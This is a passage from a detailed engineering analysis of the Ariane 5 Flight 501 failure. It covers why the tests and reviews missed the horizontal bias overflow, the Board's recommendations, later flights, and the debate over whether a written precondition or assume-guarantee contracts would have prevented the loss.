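- **Boulding syndrome:** the designers build a system that is not aware enough of its surroundings. The name comes from Kenneth Boulding, who ranked systems from simple clockworks upwards.

De Florio uses Ariane 5 to illustrate the Horning and Hidden Intelligence syndromes. His example of all three syndromes is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed or seriously injured several patients with massive overdoses. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that shut the machine down when certain errors occurred. Nobody reported these shutdowns to the Therac-25's designers, who believed the software was free of faults and removed the interlocks. The interlocks had kept the faults from doing harm on the Therac-20, much as the trajectory had on Ariane 4.

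The classification is useful because it separates making a wrong assumption about the environment from losing track of the assumption. Better records would not have kept BH small on Ariane 5, but they would have given someone a chance to notice that it would be large.

The Hidden Intelligence category is too broad for this case, though, because it groups concealed knowledge with discarded knowledge. De Florio writes that the assumption about Ariane 4 was "simply lost", but in the Board's account the partners had agreed on it and the documentation obscured it. The category also has no place for an analysis that nobody did. If the designers never worked out the range of BH, there was no such knowledge to lose. They did know that the conversion could fail and that they had left it unprotected. That alone would have been enough for a reviewer to ask how large BH would get on Ariane 5.

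The Boulding syndrome seems to fit Ariane 5, though De Florio does not apply it to that case. In Boulding's scheme, a clockwork goes through predetermined motions whatever happens around it. The alignment function assumed a stationary rocket, but it ran for its 50 seconds whether or not the rocket had left the ground. Meanwhile, the accelerometers in the same unit were measuring the climb.

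## Why did tests and reviews miss it, and what was changed?

A test can expose an unwritten assumption, because software fails when it gets a value it can't handle, whether or not anyone foresaw the problem. According to ESA, the Ariane 5 programme ran many tests and reviews and made thousands of corrections. But no test before Flight 501 ran the real SRI software through an Ariane 5 launch.

### Testing the SRI on its own

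Lions lists four levels at which the programme qualified the flight control system:

- equipment qualification, for each unit separately;
- software qualification, for the OBC's software;
- stage integration, for the equipment as assembled in the rocket's stages;
- system validation, for the flight control system as a whole.

Each level of testing was supposed to check what the previous one could not. The SRI's software counted as part of the equipment, so the software level did not cover it, and the equipment level was the main place to test it.

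The equipment tests were rigorous "with regard to all environmental factors", presumably things like heat and vibration, and went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. They did not include Ariane 5's countdown, its sequence of flight events or its trajectory. The alignment function works properly while the SRI is on a stationary bench, so vibration tests there would not reveal how it fails in flight.

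A test bench cannot reproduce the flight, because the unit would have to accelerate for half a minute and travel several kilometres. Engineers can instead mount the SRI on a turntable that turns the way the rocket will turn, so that the gyroscopes measure real rotation, and feed in simulated accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The SRI's computer then receives much the same data as it would in the air.

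If the engineers had also followed the Ariane 5 countdown, BH would have passed its limit about half a minute after the simulated lift-off, and the unit would have shut down on the bench. The Lions report concludes that such a test would have exposed the failure, whether the supplier ran it or the customer ran it before accepting the unit. Nobody ran one, mainly because the partners had left the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's specification, the document a supplier tests against.

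### A model in place of the SRI

The other good opportunity to catch the problem was in system-level testing at the Functional Simulation Facility. The facility was on the site of Aerospatiale, the Industrial Architect, which was responsible for making the parts of the launcher work together. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which a computer calculated the rocket's motion, the OBC received measurements of that motion and moved the nozzles in response, and the computer used the nozzle positions to calculate the next motion. They simulated the normal trajectory, trajectories disturbed by the atmosphere or by variations in the launcher, and equipment failures.

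Much of the equipment in these simulations was real, but software modules written for the purpose replaced the SRIs. The real SRI was used only in open-loop tests, without this feedback. The Board understood those tests to be checks of the wiring and communication over the databus.

A model of an SRI does much less than a real SRI. The simulation has already calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity, so the model only has to pass these on in the right format, perhaps with some sensor error added. It does not have to find north or estimate how good its alignment is. ESA's account of the Board's report stresses that the simulations did not include the alignment function. Without that function there was no BH to convert, so simulating the Ariane 5 trajectory could not trigger an Operand Error.

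All simulators have this limit, because the people who write one must decide how the missing component behaves, and they normally assume that it meets its specification. Their tests can then show whether the rest of the system works with a component that meets the specification, but not whether the real component does.

Simulating equipment failures does not remove this limit, because simulated equipment fails only in the ways its programmers chose. The Lions report does not say whether anyone simulated the loss of both SRIs. Such a simulation would have shown that the rocket could not survive the loss, but not that an ordinary flight would cause it.

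### The decision of 1992

The project originally planned to put real SRIs in the loop. One option was to use a three-axis turntable for the gyroscopes and calculated signals for the accelerometers, much as in the equipment test. This would have been accurate, within the limits of how fast the table could move, but quite expensive. The cheaper option was to use calculated signals for both kinds of sensor, without moving the unit. Either way, the SRI's complete software would have run, including the alignment function.

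The project chose the cheaper method. In 1992 it changed its mind and decided to leave the real SRIs out, for four reasons that Lions records:

1. The SRIs should be considered fully qualified at equipment level.
2. The OBC's navigation depends critically on precise SRI measurements, and the electronics that produced the test signals could not achieve this precision.
3. Engineers can simulate failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment.
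4. The SRI works in periods of 1 millisecond and the facility in periods of 6, which would complicate the electronics between them and might reduce the precision further.

The Board called these arguments "technically valid" but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that equipment as critical as the SRI had been validated by its own qualification or by its use on Ariane 4. A system test also has to show that the whole system works for the particular application. It would have been better to accept less accuracy in these tests and establish the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

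The Board was fairly generous to these arguments. The two about precision matter for measuring how accurately the rocket navigates, but finding an overflow does not take much precision. In the earlier illustration, which assumed linear growth, BH would have reached 133% of its limit by the time alignment stopped. If crude test signals had made every value 20% too low, BH would still have reached about 106%, and the SRI would have shut down. The argument about failure modes is a good reason to have a model as well as a real unit. The engineers could have used the model for failure cases and the real SRI for normal flights.

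The remaining claim, that the SRIs were already fully qualified, was wrong because the equipment tests had not covered the Ariane 5 trajectory. The system tests left out the real SRI on the assumption that the equipment tests had covered everything. Lions says a simulator can reasonably replace a component, but only after a careful check that the earlier levels of testing "have covered the scope completely", and nobody seems to have made that check for the SRI.

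Furniss reported a less flattering explanation from John Creland, the project manager for Cluster, who said management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. He may have been describing the same decision as Lions, who mentions technical reasons and no refusal, although he does note which method was cheaper. Creland had just lost four satellites, and nothing else in the public record confirms his account.

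### What the reviewers looked at

Lions calls reviews the "overriding means of preventing failures". All the major partners and outside experts took part in them, and in a programme of this size the reviews dealt with thousands of potential problems. The Board accepted that a design error of this kind is hard to spot. It still counted the review process as a contributory factor, because the reviewers had not fully analysed the limitations of the SRI software or noticed that the tests could not reveal them.

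The Board recommended that reviewers consider "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made", which hints at what went wrong. Someone had analysed the seven risky variables, so a reviewer who checked only that an analysis existed would have been satisfied. To assess the argument itself, the reviewer would have needed to ask how large BH could get, and on which rocket.

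The programme's attitude to software made that question less likely to be asked. According to Lions, people believed that software should be considered correct until it was shown to be at fault. On this view, a program that has flown without trouble needs no further argument. The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best current methods can demonstrate that it is correct. That rule would have required someone to show that the SRI software was correct for Ariane 5.

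### Reproducing the failure on the ground

After the accident, investigators ran the SRI software on a computer in a simulated environment, using Flight 501's actual trajectory. The simulation reproduced the events that led to the SRIs' failure, which strongly confirmed the Board's explanation. It also showed that the fault could be found on the ground by running the real software with the right inputs.

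The investigators knew what they were looking for and had data from the real flight, but neither advantage seems essential. A unit that shuts down in the middle of a test is hard to overlook. Before the launch, engineers would have had only the predicted trajectory, but de Dalmau and Gigou report that the rocket flew slightly slower than predicted, at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56 after 30 seconds, so a test with the predicted trajectory would probably have produced the overflow at least as early.

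### The Board's recommendations

The Board made 14 recommendations, eight of which concern the kind of assumption that caused the loss. The table shows how each of these would probably have affected Flight 501.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on Flight 501 |
|---|---|
| R1: Switch off alignment after lift-off, and run no software in flight unless the flight needs it | The BH conversion would not have run when BH was too large |
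| R2: Run complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as feasible and realistic inputs | The SRIs would have shut down in a test |
| R3: Do not allow any sensor to stop sending its best available data | The error would have occurred, but the SRIs would have kept sending attitude data |
| R4: Hold a software review for each item of equipment, with all restrictions on its use made explicit | Reviewers would have seen the limit on BH, if someone had recognised it as a restriction |
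| R5: Identify implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents, and verify the range of every internal variable | Someone would have had to work out how large BH gets on Ariane 5 |
| R9: Include outside reviewers, and consider the substance of arguments | A reviewer might have asked for the figure behind the supposed margin |
| R10: Put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | The supplier would have had to test the SRI for an Ariane 5 flight |
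| R12: Give justification documents the same attention as code, and keep the two consistent | The reasoning about BH would have been easier to find and question |

R1 and R3 would have saved the rocket even if nobody had learned that the assumption about BH was wrong. They are valuable because they also protect against wrong assumptions that nobody has found. R1 leaves less code running that could fail, and R3 limits the harm when something does fail.

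R2 and R10 belong together because a realistic test needs a specification of what is realistic. Together they would have revealed the overflow even if nobody had suspected BH. But a test covers only the flights engineers choose to simulate. If BH had passed its limit only in an unusually strong wind, a test of the normal trajectory would have missed it. R5 covers this case because working out a variable's range means considering every permitted flight. This is laborious, but it does not rely on a reviewer suspecting the right problem, as R9 and R12 partly do.

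Lions goes further than R4 in the body of his report, where he says that a declaration of limitations "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device" and that one for the SRI would have identified the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. But the developers could have declared only the limitations they had worked out, and their analysis of BH was incomplete.

### Repairs before Flight 502

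ESA and CNES accepted all the recommendations and turned them into a plan of more than 40 items. The engineers changed the SRI software so that alignment no longer ran in flight, and they removed the other functions not used in flight. They also changed exception handling to avoid shutting down the processor. If the processor stops anyway, the unit's output now freezes at the last valid values. These soon go out of date, but they are briefly far more accurate than the diagnostic data that threw Flight 501 off course.

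The programme also reversed the 1992 decision. It gave the Functional Simulation Facility the interfaces to run tests with a real SRI processor, and planned to simulate actual trajectories on the SRI's electronics. ESA announced "overlaps and deliberate redundancy" between the tests at successive levels. Previously, each level checked what the level before had left out, so a mistake about what had been left out meant that something went untested. Overlapping tests cost more, but such a mistake is less likely to leave a gap.

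Other changes required equipment suppliers to report how their units behave, normally and when they fail, and system engineers to tell the suppliers how the units would be used in flight. Aerospatiale took on the new role of "software architect", which required it to approve the specifications of the software inside each piece of equipment, take part in the reviews, and check how the software's use would affect the rest of the launcher. Existing software was to undergo new qualification reviews after the engineers had recorded every limit on the flights it could handle.

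De Dalmau and Gigou report that the system-level analysis of the software found no fundamental problem but led to some improvements. For example, the programme decided that the back-up OBC's processor would no longer be shut off after an anomaly. The Board had suspected that the thinking behind the SRI's shutdown rule extended to other Ariane 5 software, and this change suggests that it was right.

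In September 1996, ESA was aiming to launch Flight 502 in mid-April 1997, but it did not launch until 30 October 1997. ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) attributes part of the delay to checks that went beyond the Board's recommendations and were meant to increase the launcher's margins. Furniss reported another reason, that data from Flight 501 had indicated instabilities in the sideways loads on the rocket. According to ESA's *Ariane 502, final steps before launch* (1997), the remaining work included verifying the data in the mathematical model that simulates flight, so the programme had doubts about its simulation of the rocket as well as its simulation of the SRI.

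Flight 501 also had unexplained pressure variations in the actuators of the main engine's nozzle. De Dalmau and Gigou say the likely cause was buffeting, a coupling between the airflow and the rear structure of the rocket. Later tests confirmed the effect and showed that it would not grow out of control.

### Flights 502 and 503

Flight 502 carried two instrumented platforms and a small technology satellite. After a preliminary analysis, ESA reported that the software, guidance and electrical systems had worked correctly. But the main stage rolled more than it should have and its engine shut down early. The orbit's highest point was about 27,000 km instead of the planned 36,000 km.

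The cause was a torque of 900 newton metres about the rocket's long axis, roughly what a 90-kilogram person exerts by hanging from the end of a one-metre bar. This is small for a rocket, but it acted for minutes. While the boosters are attached, the OBC can cancel a roll by swivelling their nozzles in opposite directions. After they separate, only the Vulcain is left, and swivelling one nozzle on the centre line cannot stop a roll, so small attitude-control thrusters have to do it.

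ESA's first explanation, according to FlightGlobal, was an unexpected reaction to the separation of the boosters. Further analysis narrowed the possibilities to a broken rod on the turbine exhaust lines or a rough surface inside the Vulcain's nozzle, which would make the outer layer of the exhaust spiral. Engineers then fired the engine three times on a test stand that could measure roll torque. ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) says all three firings produced torque very similar to that in flight, which confirmed that the roughness was to blame. Aviation Week's *FLIGHT DATA ANALYSIS* links the roughness to the nozzle's spiral cooling structure.

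This was another wrong assumption about the physical environment only if the environment can include the launcher's own engine. Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Roll* describes the torque as "higher than expected", so the engineers had expected some torque, but their figure was too low. The engine is part of the launcher, but it is also part of the environment in which the attitude-control thrusters work, and it produced more torque than the thrusters' designers had allowed for. The published accounts don't explain where the expected figure came from. It may have come from a faulty analysis, or nobody may have studied the effect closely. Unlike the SRI, the Vulcain was a new engine, so a programme can make this sort of mistake without reusing anything.

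The early shutdown is a closer parallel to Flight 501. ESA confirmed that the roll caused the shutdown. Apparently the rotation moved the propellant towards the tank walls, and the level sensors indicated that the tank was nearly empty when it was not. If so, the sensors were accurate only while the propellant lay as it does in a rocket that isn't spinning, much as the alignment function gave meaningful results only while the rocket stood still.

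For Flight 503, engineers changed the angle of the turbine exhausts to counteract the known torque. SpaceDaily reported that they also greatly increased the power of the attitude-control system in case of other disturbances. The rocket flew on 21 October 1998 with a dummy satellite and a re-entry capsule. ESA's *ARIANE-5 completes an outstandingly successful test flight* (1998) gives the highest point of the dummy's orbit as 35,863 km, within the 200 km tolerance around the predicted 35,898 km. ESA declared the launcher qualified, a little over two years after the loss of Flight 501.

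## Would a written precondition have prevented the loss?

In January 1997, Jézéquel and Meyer argued in a two-page article in the magazine *Computer* that the programmers should have stated the limit on BH at the start of the routine that converted it, and that this would probably have prevented the loss. This was the article's main remedy, whereas the Board had proposed fourteen. Garlington thought there was too little evidence that a stated limit would have prevented the loss. Le Lann had argued in December 1996 that setting the limit was not a programmer's job.

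### The case for a contract

Bertrand Meyer headed the company that created the programming language Eiffel, which supports a method called Design by Contract. The method treats each routine (a named piece of program that other parts can call) as one side of an agreement. The caller must ensure the precondition, and the routine delivers the *postcondition* in return. For a square-root routine, the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals the input. An *invariant* is something that stays true throughout.

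Programmers call all these statements *assertions*. In Eiffel they are part of the program, so the compiler can insert a check for each one. A tool can also extract them into a summary for people who don't want to read the code.

Jézéquel and Meyer reach their diagnosis by ruling out other causes. They rule out management, because the programme had systematic procedures for documentation and validation, and the language, because Ada could have caught the exception. They rule out design and programming, because an analysis had shown that BH could not overflow on Ariane 4, although the Board's findings cast doubt on that analysis. They also rule out testing, because nobody can test everything. This last argument is weak, because the missing test was a simulation of one ordinary flight.

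That leaves reuse. More exactly, it leaves a "reuse specification error", by which they mean that the program came over from Ariane 4 without a precise statement of what it needed. They propose to put this statement in the routine itself:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

The word "require" introduces the precondition, and DOUBLE is Eiffel's name for a 64-bit floating-point number.

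The article gives three ways a written precondition could have helped. The most important is review, because quality-assurance staff would have had a list of preconditions, and any team "worth its salt" would have checked that every call met them. The second is testing, where a compiler option turns the checks on and the error "might have been caught then". The third is keeping the checks on in flight, though the article accepts that the SRI's workload target would probably have ruled this out.

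Tom DeMarco, co-author of a well-known book on software teams, supported Jézéquel and Meyer in a letter to the magazine, which they reprint with the online version of their article. He claims that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem, but the Board had already shown that running the real software with the real trajectory would have revealed it.

### Correcting the precondition

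Garlington begins with the proposed code, which he finds "neither correct nor complete". In the online version, the routine takes an INTEGER. The SRI failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so a routine that receives an integer would start too late to prevent the failure. This objection does not apply to the printed version, where the routine takes a DOUBLE.

Garlington's other two objections apply to both. The precondition sets a maximum but no minimum, so it accepts any negative number, including those below −32,768, which do not fit into 16 bits either. The article also does not explain where Maximum_bias comes from. If a programmer copies it from the system specification, and the program scales BH differently, the precondition can accept values that do not fit. In his invented example, the range from −25 to 25 uses the full range of 16-bit integers. If the specification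 allows a bias of up to 30, a precondition with that maximum would accept 26, and the conversion would still fail.

A correct precondition is not hard to find. Baber (2002), in *The Ariane 5 explosion as seen by a software engineer*, derives one by working backwards from the result. He writes the conversion as y := int(x), where x is a floating-point number, y is a 16-bit integer, and int rounds x up or down to a whole number. The conversion succeeds only if int(x) is between −32,768 and 32,767, the range y can hold. Because int could round a value such as 32,767.4 up and out of that range, the safe condition is that x itself lies between −32,768 and 32,767.

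If the program divides BH by a constant before converting it, as the scanned code of uncertain origin seems to do, the corrected precondition is:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias / Scale >= -32768
        horizontal_bias / Scale <= 32767
```

Scale is the amount of bias that one unit of the integer represents. Garlington points out that BH measures an error and should therefore never be negative. A stricter precondition could also reject negative values, as a sign that something went wrong earlier in the calculation.

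Baber derived his condition from the types of the two numbers. Any programmer who sees a 64-bit floating-point number being converted to 16 bits can do the same without knowing anything about rockets. The SRI's developers had already found seven variables that might not fit, so they would have learned nothing new from writing the condition down. It would have been more useful to later readers, who could have seen that BH had a limit, but they would still have needed to know how large BH gets in flight.

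### From the conversion back to the flight

The Ariane 5 programme reused the whole unit from Ariane 4, including both the code that calculated BH and the code that converted it. A reviewer who looked only at the call between them would therefore have found old code on both sides. The article assumes instead that new Ariane 5 software called an old Ariane 4 routine, so that a reviewer could compare what the caller supplied with what the routine required.

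To find the conflict, someone would have had to trace the condition further back. BH is within its limits if the alignment calculation produces a small enough number, which it does if the accelerometers and gyroscopes measure small enough movements. Those movements depend on how the rocket flies during the 50 seconds that alignment runs. Traced this far, the precondition becomes an environment assumption that a flight engineer can check. Baber's most useful criticism seems to be that nobody "followed back" the restriction to values computed earlier.

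The earlier illustration of BH's growth suggests what the result might look like. On Ariane 4, BH reached about 27% of its limit by the end of alignment if it grew in proportion to time, and about 36% if it grew with the square of time. The launcher's horizontal velocity could therefore have built up about 3.75 times as fast in the first case, or 2.8 times in the second, before BH overflowed. A cautious specification would have restricted the SRI to launchers that stay below the lower figure. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's, so even a reader who didn't understand Ada or 16-bit integers could see that it was outside that restriction.

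These figures are invented, but the real ones would have been just as easy to use. However, someone first had to work out how large BH got on Ariane 4, and the Board found no sign that the designers had fully done so.

### Would a reviewer have caught it?

Garlington lists the steps that must all succeed for a written assertion to have any effect in a review. The table adds how far the corrected precondition would have helped with each step.

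| What has to happen | Garlington's doubt | Does the corrected precondition help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the assertion, and writes it correctly | The team thought the overflow improbable, and the person who makes a mistake may repeat it in the assertion | Yes, if someone writes it at all |
| The review team has the right expertise | The fault lay in how the SRI worked within the launcher, and another company was responsible for the launcher | No |
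| The team reads the assertion | Senior system engineers often prefer documents in English to source code | Partly, if a tool extracts it from the code |
| The team examines it fully | Each assertion can take real work, and there are many of them | No |
| The team has the data | The partners had left the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's specification | No |

He probably overstates the amount of work. A program with contracts throughout would contain many assertions, but the developers had already narrowed the dangerous conversions to seven and had protected four. Reviewers who started from that analysis would have had three ranges to work out.

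The missing trajectory is the more serious obstacle, but it could also have worked as a warning. A reviewer who has to sign a statement that BH stays within its limits on Ariane 5 cannot check it without knowing how Ariane 5 flies, and so must either ask for the trajectory or sign without checking. Garlington doubts that a reviewer would have insisted on seeing the trajectory, because all the partners had agreed to leave it out. He adds that a reviewer from the prime contractor, who could get the data, might be the person who had decided to leave it out.

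The written precondition would therefore have made the gap hard to miss if reviewers had to produce evidence that every precondition held in the new setting, a rule the article mostly takes for granted. Reviewers who only had to read the preconditions could have overlooked the BH limit in a long list.

### In tests and in flight

The other two effects are easier to judge. No test before the launch ran the SRI software through an Ariane 5 flight. BH stayed small on a stationary bench, and the simulations of complete flights did not calculate BH, so no test would have violated the precondition.

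A test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have found the fault even without a written precondition, because the SRI would have shut down. An assertion would have shown the engineers more clearly why it shut down, which can save days of searching.

Garlington also objects to testing with the checks on and flying with them off. The checks take time, so they can hide faults that depend on timing. The flight version is also a different program from the one that passed the tests. He had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with exceptions on and wrong code with them suppressed. Nick Leaton, an Eiffel supporter, answered that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they do not trust. The objection matters for other projects but not for Flight 501, because neither version would have been tested with the inputs that exposed the fault.

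Leaving the checks on in flight would not have prevented the loss either. When a precondition fails, the program raises an exception, so under the SRI's shutdown rule the unit would have stopped just before the conversion instead of during it. To save the rocket, the designers would also have had to decide what the SRI should do after a failed check, such as replacing BH with the largest number that fits.

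### The replies

Jézéquel collected the debate from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, on a web page titled *Usenet comments on "Put it in the contract"*, and added a reply. He writes that contracts are not sufficient, because a team also needs a proper engineering process, and not necessary, because a team of geniuses could do without them. He does think someone must check a component's specification before reusing it. He also thinks Garlington attaches too much importance to where the assertions are. Although they are in the code, they belong to the component's specification, and tools can extract them for an engineer who never opens the code.

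This reply addresses the objection that senior engineers don't read code, and it fits the reuse of a whole unit better than the article did. Jézéquel now describes an engineer who asks whether "the perfectly valid Ariane4 SRI" suits the new launcher. But the engineer would still need to know the trajectory, and someone must already have turned the limit on BH into a condition on the flight. In a message that Garlington quotes, Jézéquel says simple assertions could have expressed the hidden assumption, but it is "still an open question" whether this works for a full-sized mission-critical system.

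Wes Groleau, an engineer at a defence company, noticed that the Board had recommended something similar. Lions says that a declaration of the SRI's limitations would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. In a comment on Jézéquel's page, Groleau concludes that Meyer was nearly right but should have written that a contract "might" have prevented the failure, not that it probably would have. That seems fair. Robert White, who worked on embedded software, saw nothing new in the idea, because aerospace companies had long written down requirements and tested against them. He blamed the crash on a failure to follow that practice.

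Meyer defended the stronger claim in *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)* (1997), a Usenet thread that Garlington opened, calling Design by Contract "a necessary condition to avoid more Ariane-like failures". Robert Dewar, a professor and an advocate of Ada, answered that the argument showed at best that contracts might have been sufficient, and that to prove them necessary, Meyer would have to show that no other method could succeed. Three days later, another participant objected that the article presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw. Meyer denied that it made this claim, "which would be silly", and said that after the fact one can think of many methods that could have found a bug.

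These statements are compatible only if "necessary" refers to a class of future failures and not to the one that had happened. Even then, Dewar's objection stands, because testing the real unit with the right inputs can reveal a limit that nobody wrote down. Eachus (1997), in *Trust but verify*, quotes Meyer as saying that contracts are no reason to skip simulation, testing, inspections or independent reviews. By the end of August, Meyer maintained that he and others had answered the critique in detail, and Garlington asked him to name a specific answer.

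Part of the dispute was about whether the programming language matters. Garlington quotes Jézéquel as saying that anyone can use Design by Contract in any language, and that Ada's declarations of a number's permitted range are "a kind of contract". Meyer accepted only Eiffel and the less well-known Sather as adequate.

The best evidence for Meyer's side comes from Ted Velkoff, a programmer whose account is also on Jézéquel's page. He had written about 4,000 lines each of Ada and C++ with the contracts as comments. This worked, but he had to keep the comments and the checks consistent by hand, and he guessed that only about a fifth of a large team would make the effort. In Eiffel the tools did most of this for him. His account is one person's experience plus a guess, and it concerns how easily contracts stay up to date, which was not the problem on Ariane 5.

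### Le Lann's diagnosis

Le Lann places the mistake before anyone wrote a line of code. He divides the early work on a computer system into three phases:

1. Engineers turn the customer's description of the mission and its environment into a complete statement of the problem.
2. They design a general solution and prove that it works, leaving the actual numbers open.
3. They fill in the numbers for one particular mission, such as processor speeds and the sizes of memory blocks. He calls this dimensioning.

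He compares the design to a theorem that holds for every value of x, and dimensioning to applying that theorem to one value. Programmers start work only after all three phases.

In this scheme, the 16 bits for BH are a dimension, like the size of a fuel tank. The right size follows from what he calls "pure Physics", so a programmer cannot calculate it. His method requires a list of the variables that depend on the flight. Nobody made one, so nobody changed the number. In his view, therefore, proofs that every module met the specifications of the time would have succeeded, and the rocket would still have been lost.

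Le Lann uses a thought experiment to argue that software was not the problem. In it, a hardware chip does the same conversion and the flight still fails. The Board would then have reported a hardware design error, which he thinks would have been "equally meaningless".

The example shows that wrong ranges also occur outside software, but it does not show that written limits are useless. Chip makers publish the range of inputs their products accept, and engineers check it before they put a chip in a new machine.

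Le Lann also assumes that the rest of the SRI would have reacted to the chip in the same way. If the chip had reported the overflow, the shutdown rule would have stopped the unit as before. But a chip that dropped the surplus bits would have produced a wrong BH without raising an alarm. That would have been dangerous if BH helped to steer the nozzles, as Le Lann believed, but Lions describes it as internal to the alignment function, so the rocket would probably have kept flying. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that the program was putting the value on a 16-bit bus, so other equipment may have received it, but nothing in the Board's account suggests that any of it used the value to steer.

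### The dispute with the Board

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Le Lann disputes both kinds of error. He writes that the specification was incomplete, not erroneous, and that the programmers designed a conversion that was correct for the specification they had. Nobody had told them how large BH could be. He argues that calling this a software design error is like calling the choice of a processor that is too slow a software design error.

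His defence of the programmers is largely fair. Lions says that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it" when it made the SRI stop after an exception. But the developers did more than accept a given size for BH. They knew that the conversion could fail, and they helped decide to leave it unprotected, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. That can reasonably be called a design error, even though people at several companies shared responsibility for it.

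Le Lann also complains that the Board's recommendations deal almost exclusively with software engineering, but several do not. The Board asked for trajectory data in specifications, complete tests with real equipment, and clearer responsibilities among the partners. These are close to what Le Lann wanted, except that he also demanded proofs.

In his later article, Le Lann attributes the failure solely to the alignment function running after lift-off, when Ariane 5 did not need it. He argues that only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known it was unnecessary. He also points out that flights 502 and 503 flew with alignment off, so their success was not due to any correction of the BH conversion.

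This is a good argument for switching the function off, but it does not show that the running function was the only cause. A protected conversion or a different shutdown rule would also have saved the flight with the function still on. Le Lann calls it the only cause because no other factor comes before it in the chain of events, but the partners' agreement to leave out the trajectory also came long before the launch. He concedes that a good software method might have led someone, "maybe, with luck", to ask when alignment should run and how large the horizontal velocity could be. Jézéquel and Meyer hoped a contract would prompt such questions, so they disagree with Le Lann mainly about how likely that was.

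### Two more classifications

Ladkin (1998) disputes the process of elimination that Jézéquel and Meyer use to explain the failure. He divides a system into requirements, design and hardware. Everyone agrees that the hardware worked, and Jézéquel and Meyer rule out a design error, so he argues that they should have concluded that the requirements were wrong. Instead, they recommend notes on individual routines, which is a change to the design.

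Yet Ladkin ends up close to their position. He thinks that writing down the permitted range of data is good practice, and that a programming language should force programmers to mark every exception they have chosen not to handle. Reviewers of the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) would then see the mark and ask about it, though he admits they might skim over it. He is less impressed by Baber, since the SRI's developers had considered range checks and rejected the one for BH. He calls Le Lann's argument "compelling" in an overview for the University of Bielefeld.

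In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (1997), Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering researcher at Imperial College London, lists the explanations he had heard. Programmers blamed a programming error, designers a design error, requirements engineers the requirements, test engineers the tests, and project managers the management. He considers all of these explanations valid and adds another, inadequate risk management. The developers had to choose between protecting every conversion and keeping the computer's workload low. He thinks they chose correctly for Ariane 4, but nobody reconsidered the choice when the requirements changed. A colleague pointed out that the people who gave these explanations were researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame.

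Nuseibeh therefore counts poor management among the causes, while Ladkin accepts the article's claim that management was not at fault. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson goes further than Nuseibeh. She compared several accidents and found similar problems in each, including complacency about software, unclear responsibility and poor flow of information.

### Facts, words and remedies

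Some of these disagreements are about facts. Jézéquel and Meyer say a document stated the 16-bit limit on BH, while Garlington finds the Board's wording ambiguous. The restricted technical report may contain the answer. Le Lann and the Board differ on what the OBC did with BH, and reading the code would settle this. The most important factual question is whether reviewers would have caught a correctly written precondition. Garlington notes that Jézéquel and Meyer give no figures on how accurate reviews are for a system of this size, and he has only his own experience to go on. Someone could measure this by giving review teams a component whose preconditions the new system violates and counting how many notice.

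The argument over whether this was a design error, a requirements error, a reuse specification error or a system engineering fault is mostly about words. All sides accept that the programme reused the SRI without comparing the limit on BH with the new trajectory. Ladkin uses "cause" for any factor without which the accident would not have happened, so there can be many, while Le Lann uses it for the first factor in the chain.

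The labels still matter in practice, because each one gives the work to different people.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What it needed on Flight 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse specification error (Jézéquel and Meyer) | A written contract for every reusable component, which someone checks before reuse | A reviewer with the Ariane 5 trajectory |
| System engineering fault (Le Lann) | System engineers decide when each function runs and how large each value can get, before programming starts | A complete list of functions and variables; for the decision to stop alignment at lift-off, no knowledge of BH |
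| Requirements error (Ladkin) | Carry old limits into the new requirements, mark unhandled exceptions, and test the whole system | Someone who copies the limit across, or a test with a real SRI |
| Failure of risk management (Nuseibeh) | Review earlier risky decisions whenever the requirements change | A record of the decision that the new project can find |
| Specification and design errors in the software (the Board) | State restrictions, check ranges, test with real equipment, and stop shutting down on every exception | Any one of several changes, some of which work even if nobody suspects BH |

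A project can adopt all of these, and some depend on each other. A contract is of little use until someone who knows the flight supplies the numbers and they reach the people who build and review the component.

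## What does a proof about a component establish when its environment changes?

Le Lann argued that engineers could have proved every module correct against the specifications of the time and still have lost the rocket. A proof about a component nearly always shows only that the component does its job if the things around it behave in a certain way. The proof remains valid when the component is moved to a new rocket, but that condition can become false. Computer scientists write such claims as assume-guarantee contracts, which make clear what someone has to check before reusing a component.

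### Contracts and the reuse condition

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) built a general model of contracts in which a component M is the set of all the behaviours it could take part in. A behaviour is one complete history of what passes between a component and its surroundings. For the SRI, a behaviour would be the record of a whole flight, with every movement the sensors measured and every number the unit sent to the OBC.

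A contract is a pair of sets, (A, G). A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings act as the designers assumed, and G contains those in which the component does what they promised. M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour of the component that is compatible with A also belongs to G. Suppose the assumption for a bathroom scale is that the load is at most 150 kg, and the guarantee is that the reading is within 1 kg of the true weight. A scale that shows nonsense at 200 kg still satisfies this contract, because behaviours outside A don't count.

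Now let E be the set of all behaviours that a new environment permits. The guarantee carries over if

E ⊆ A

because then M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G. This is the reuse condition. Engineers who can show that it holds do not need a new proof about the component, or even access to its code. All the work goes into *discharging the assumption*, which means showing by proof, test or other evidence that A holds in the new setting. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A component may go on working outside A, but the contract gives no reason to expect it.

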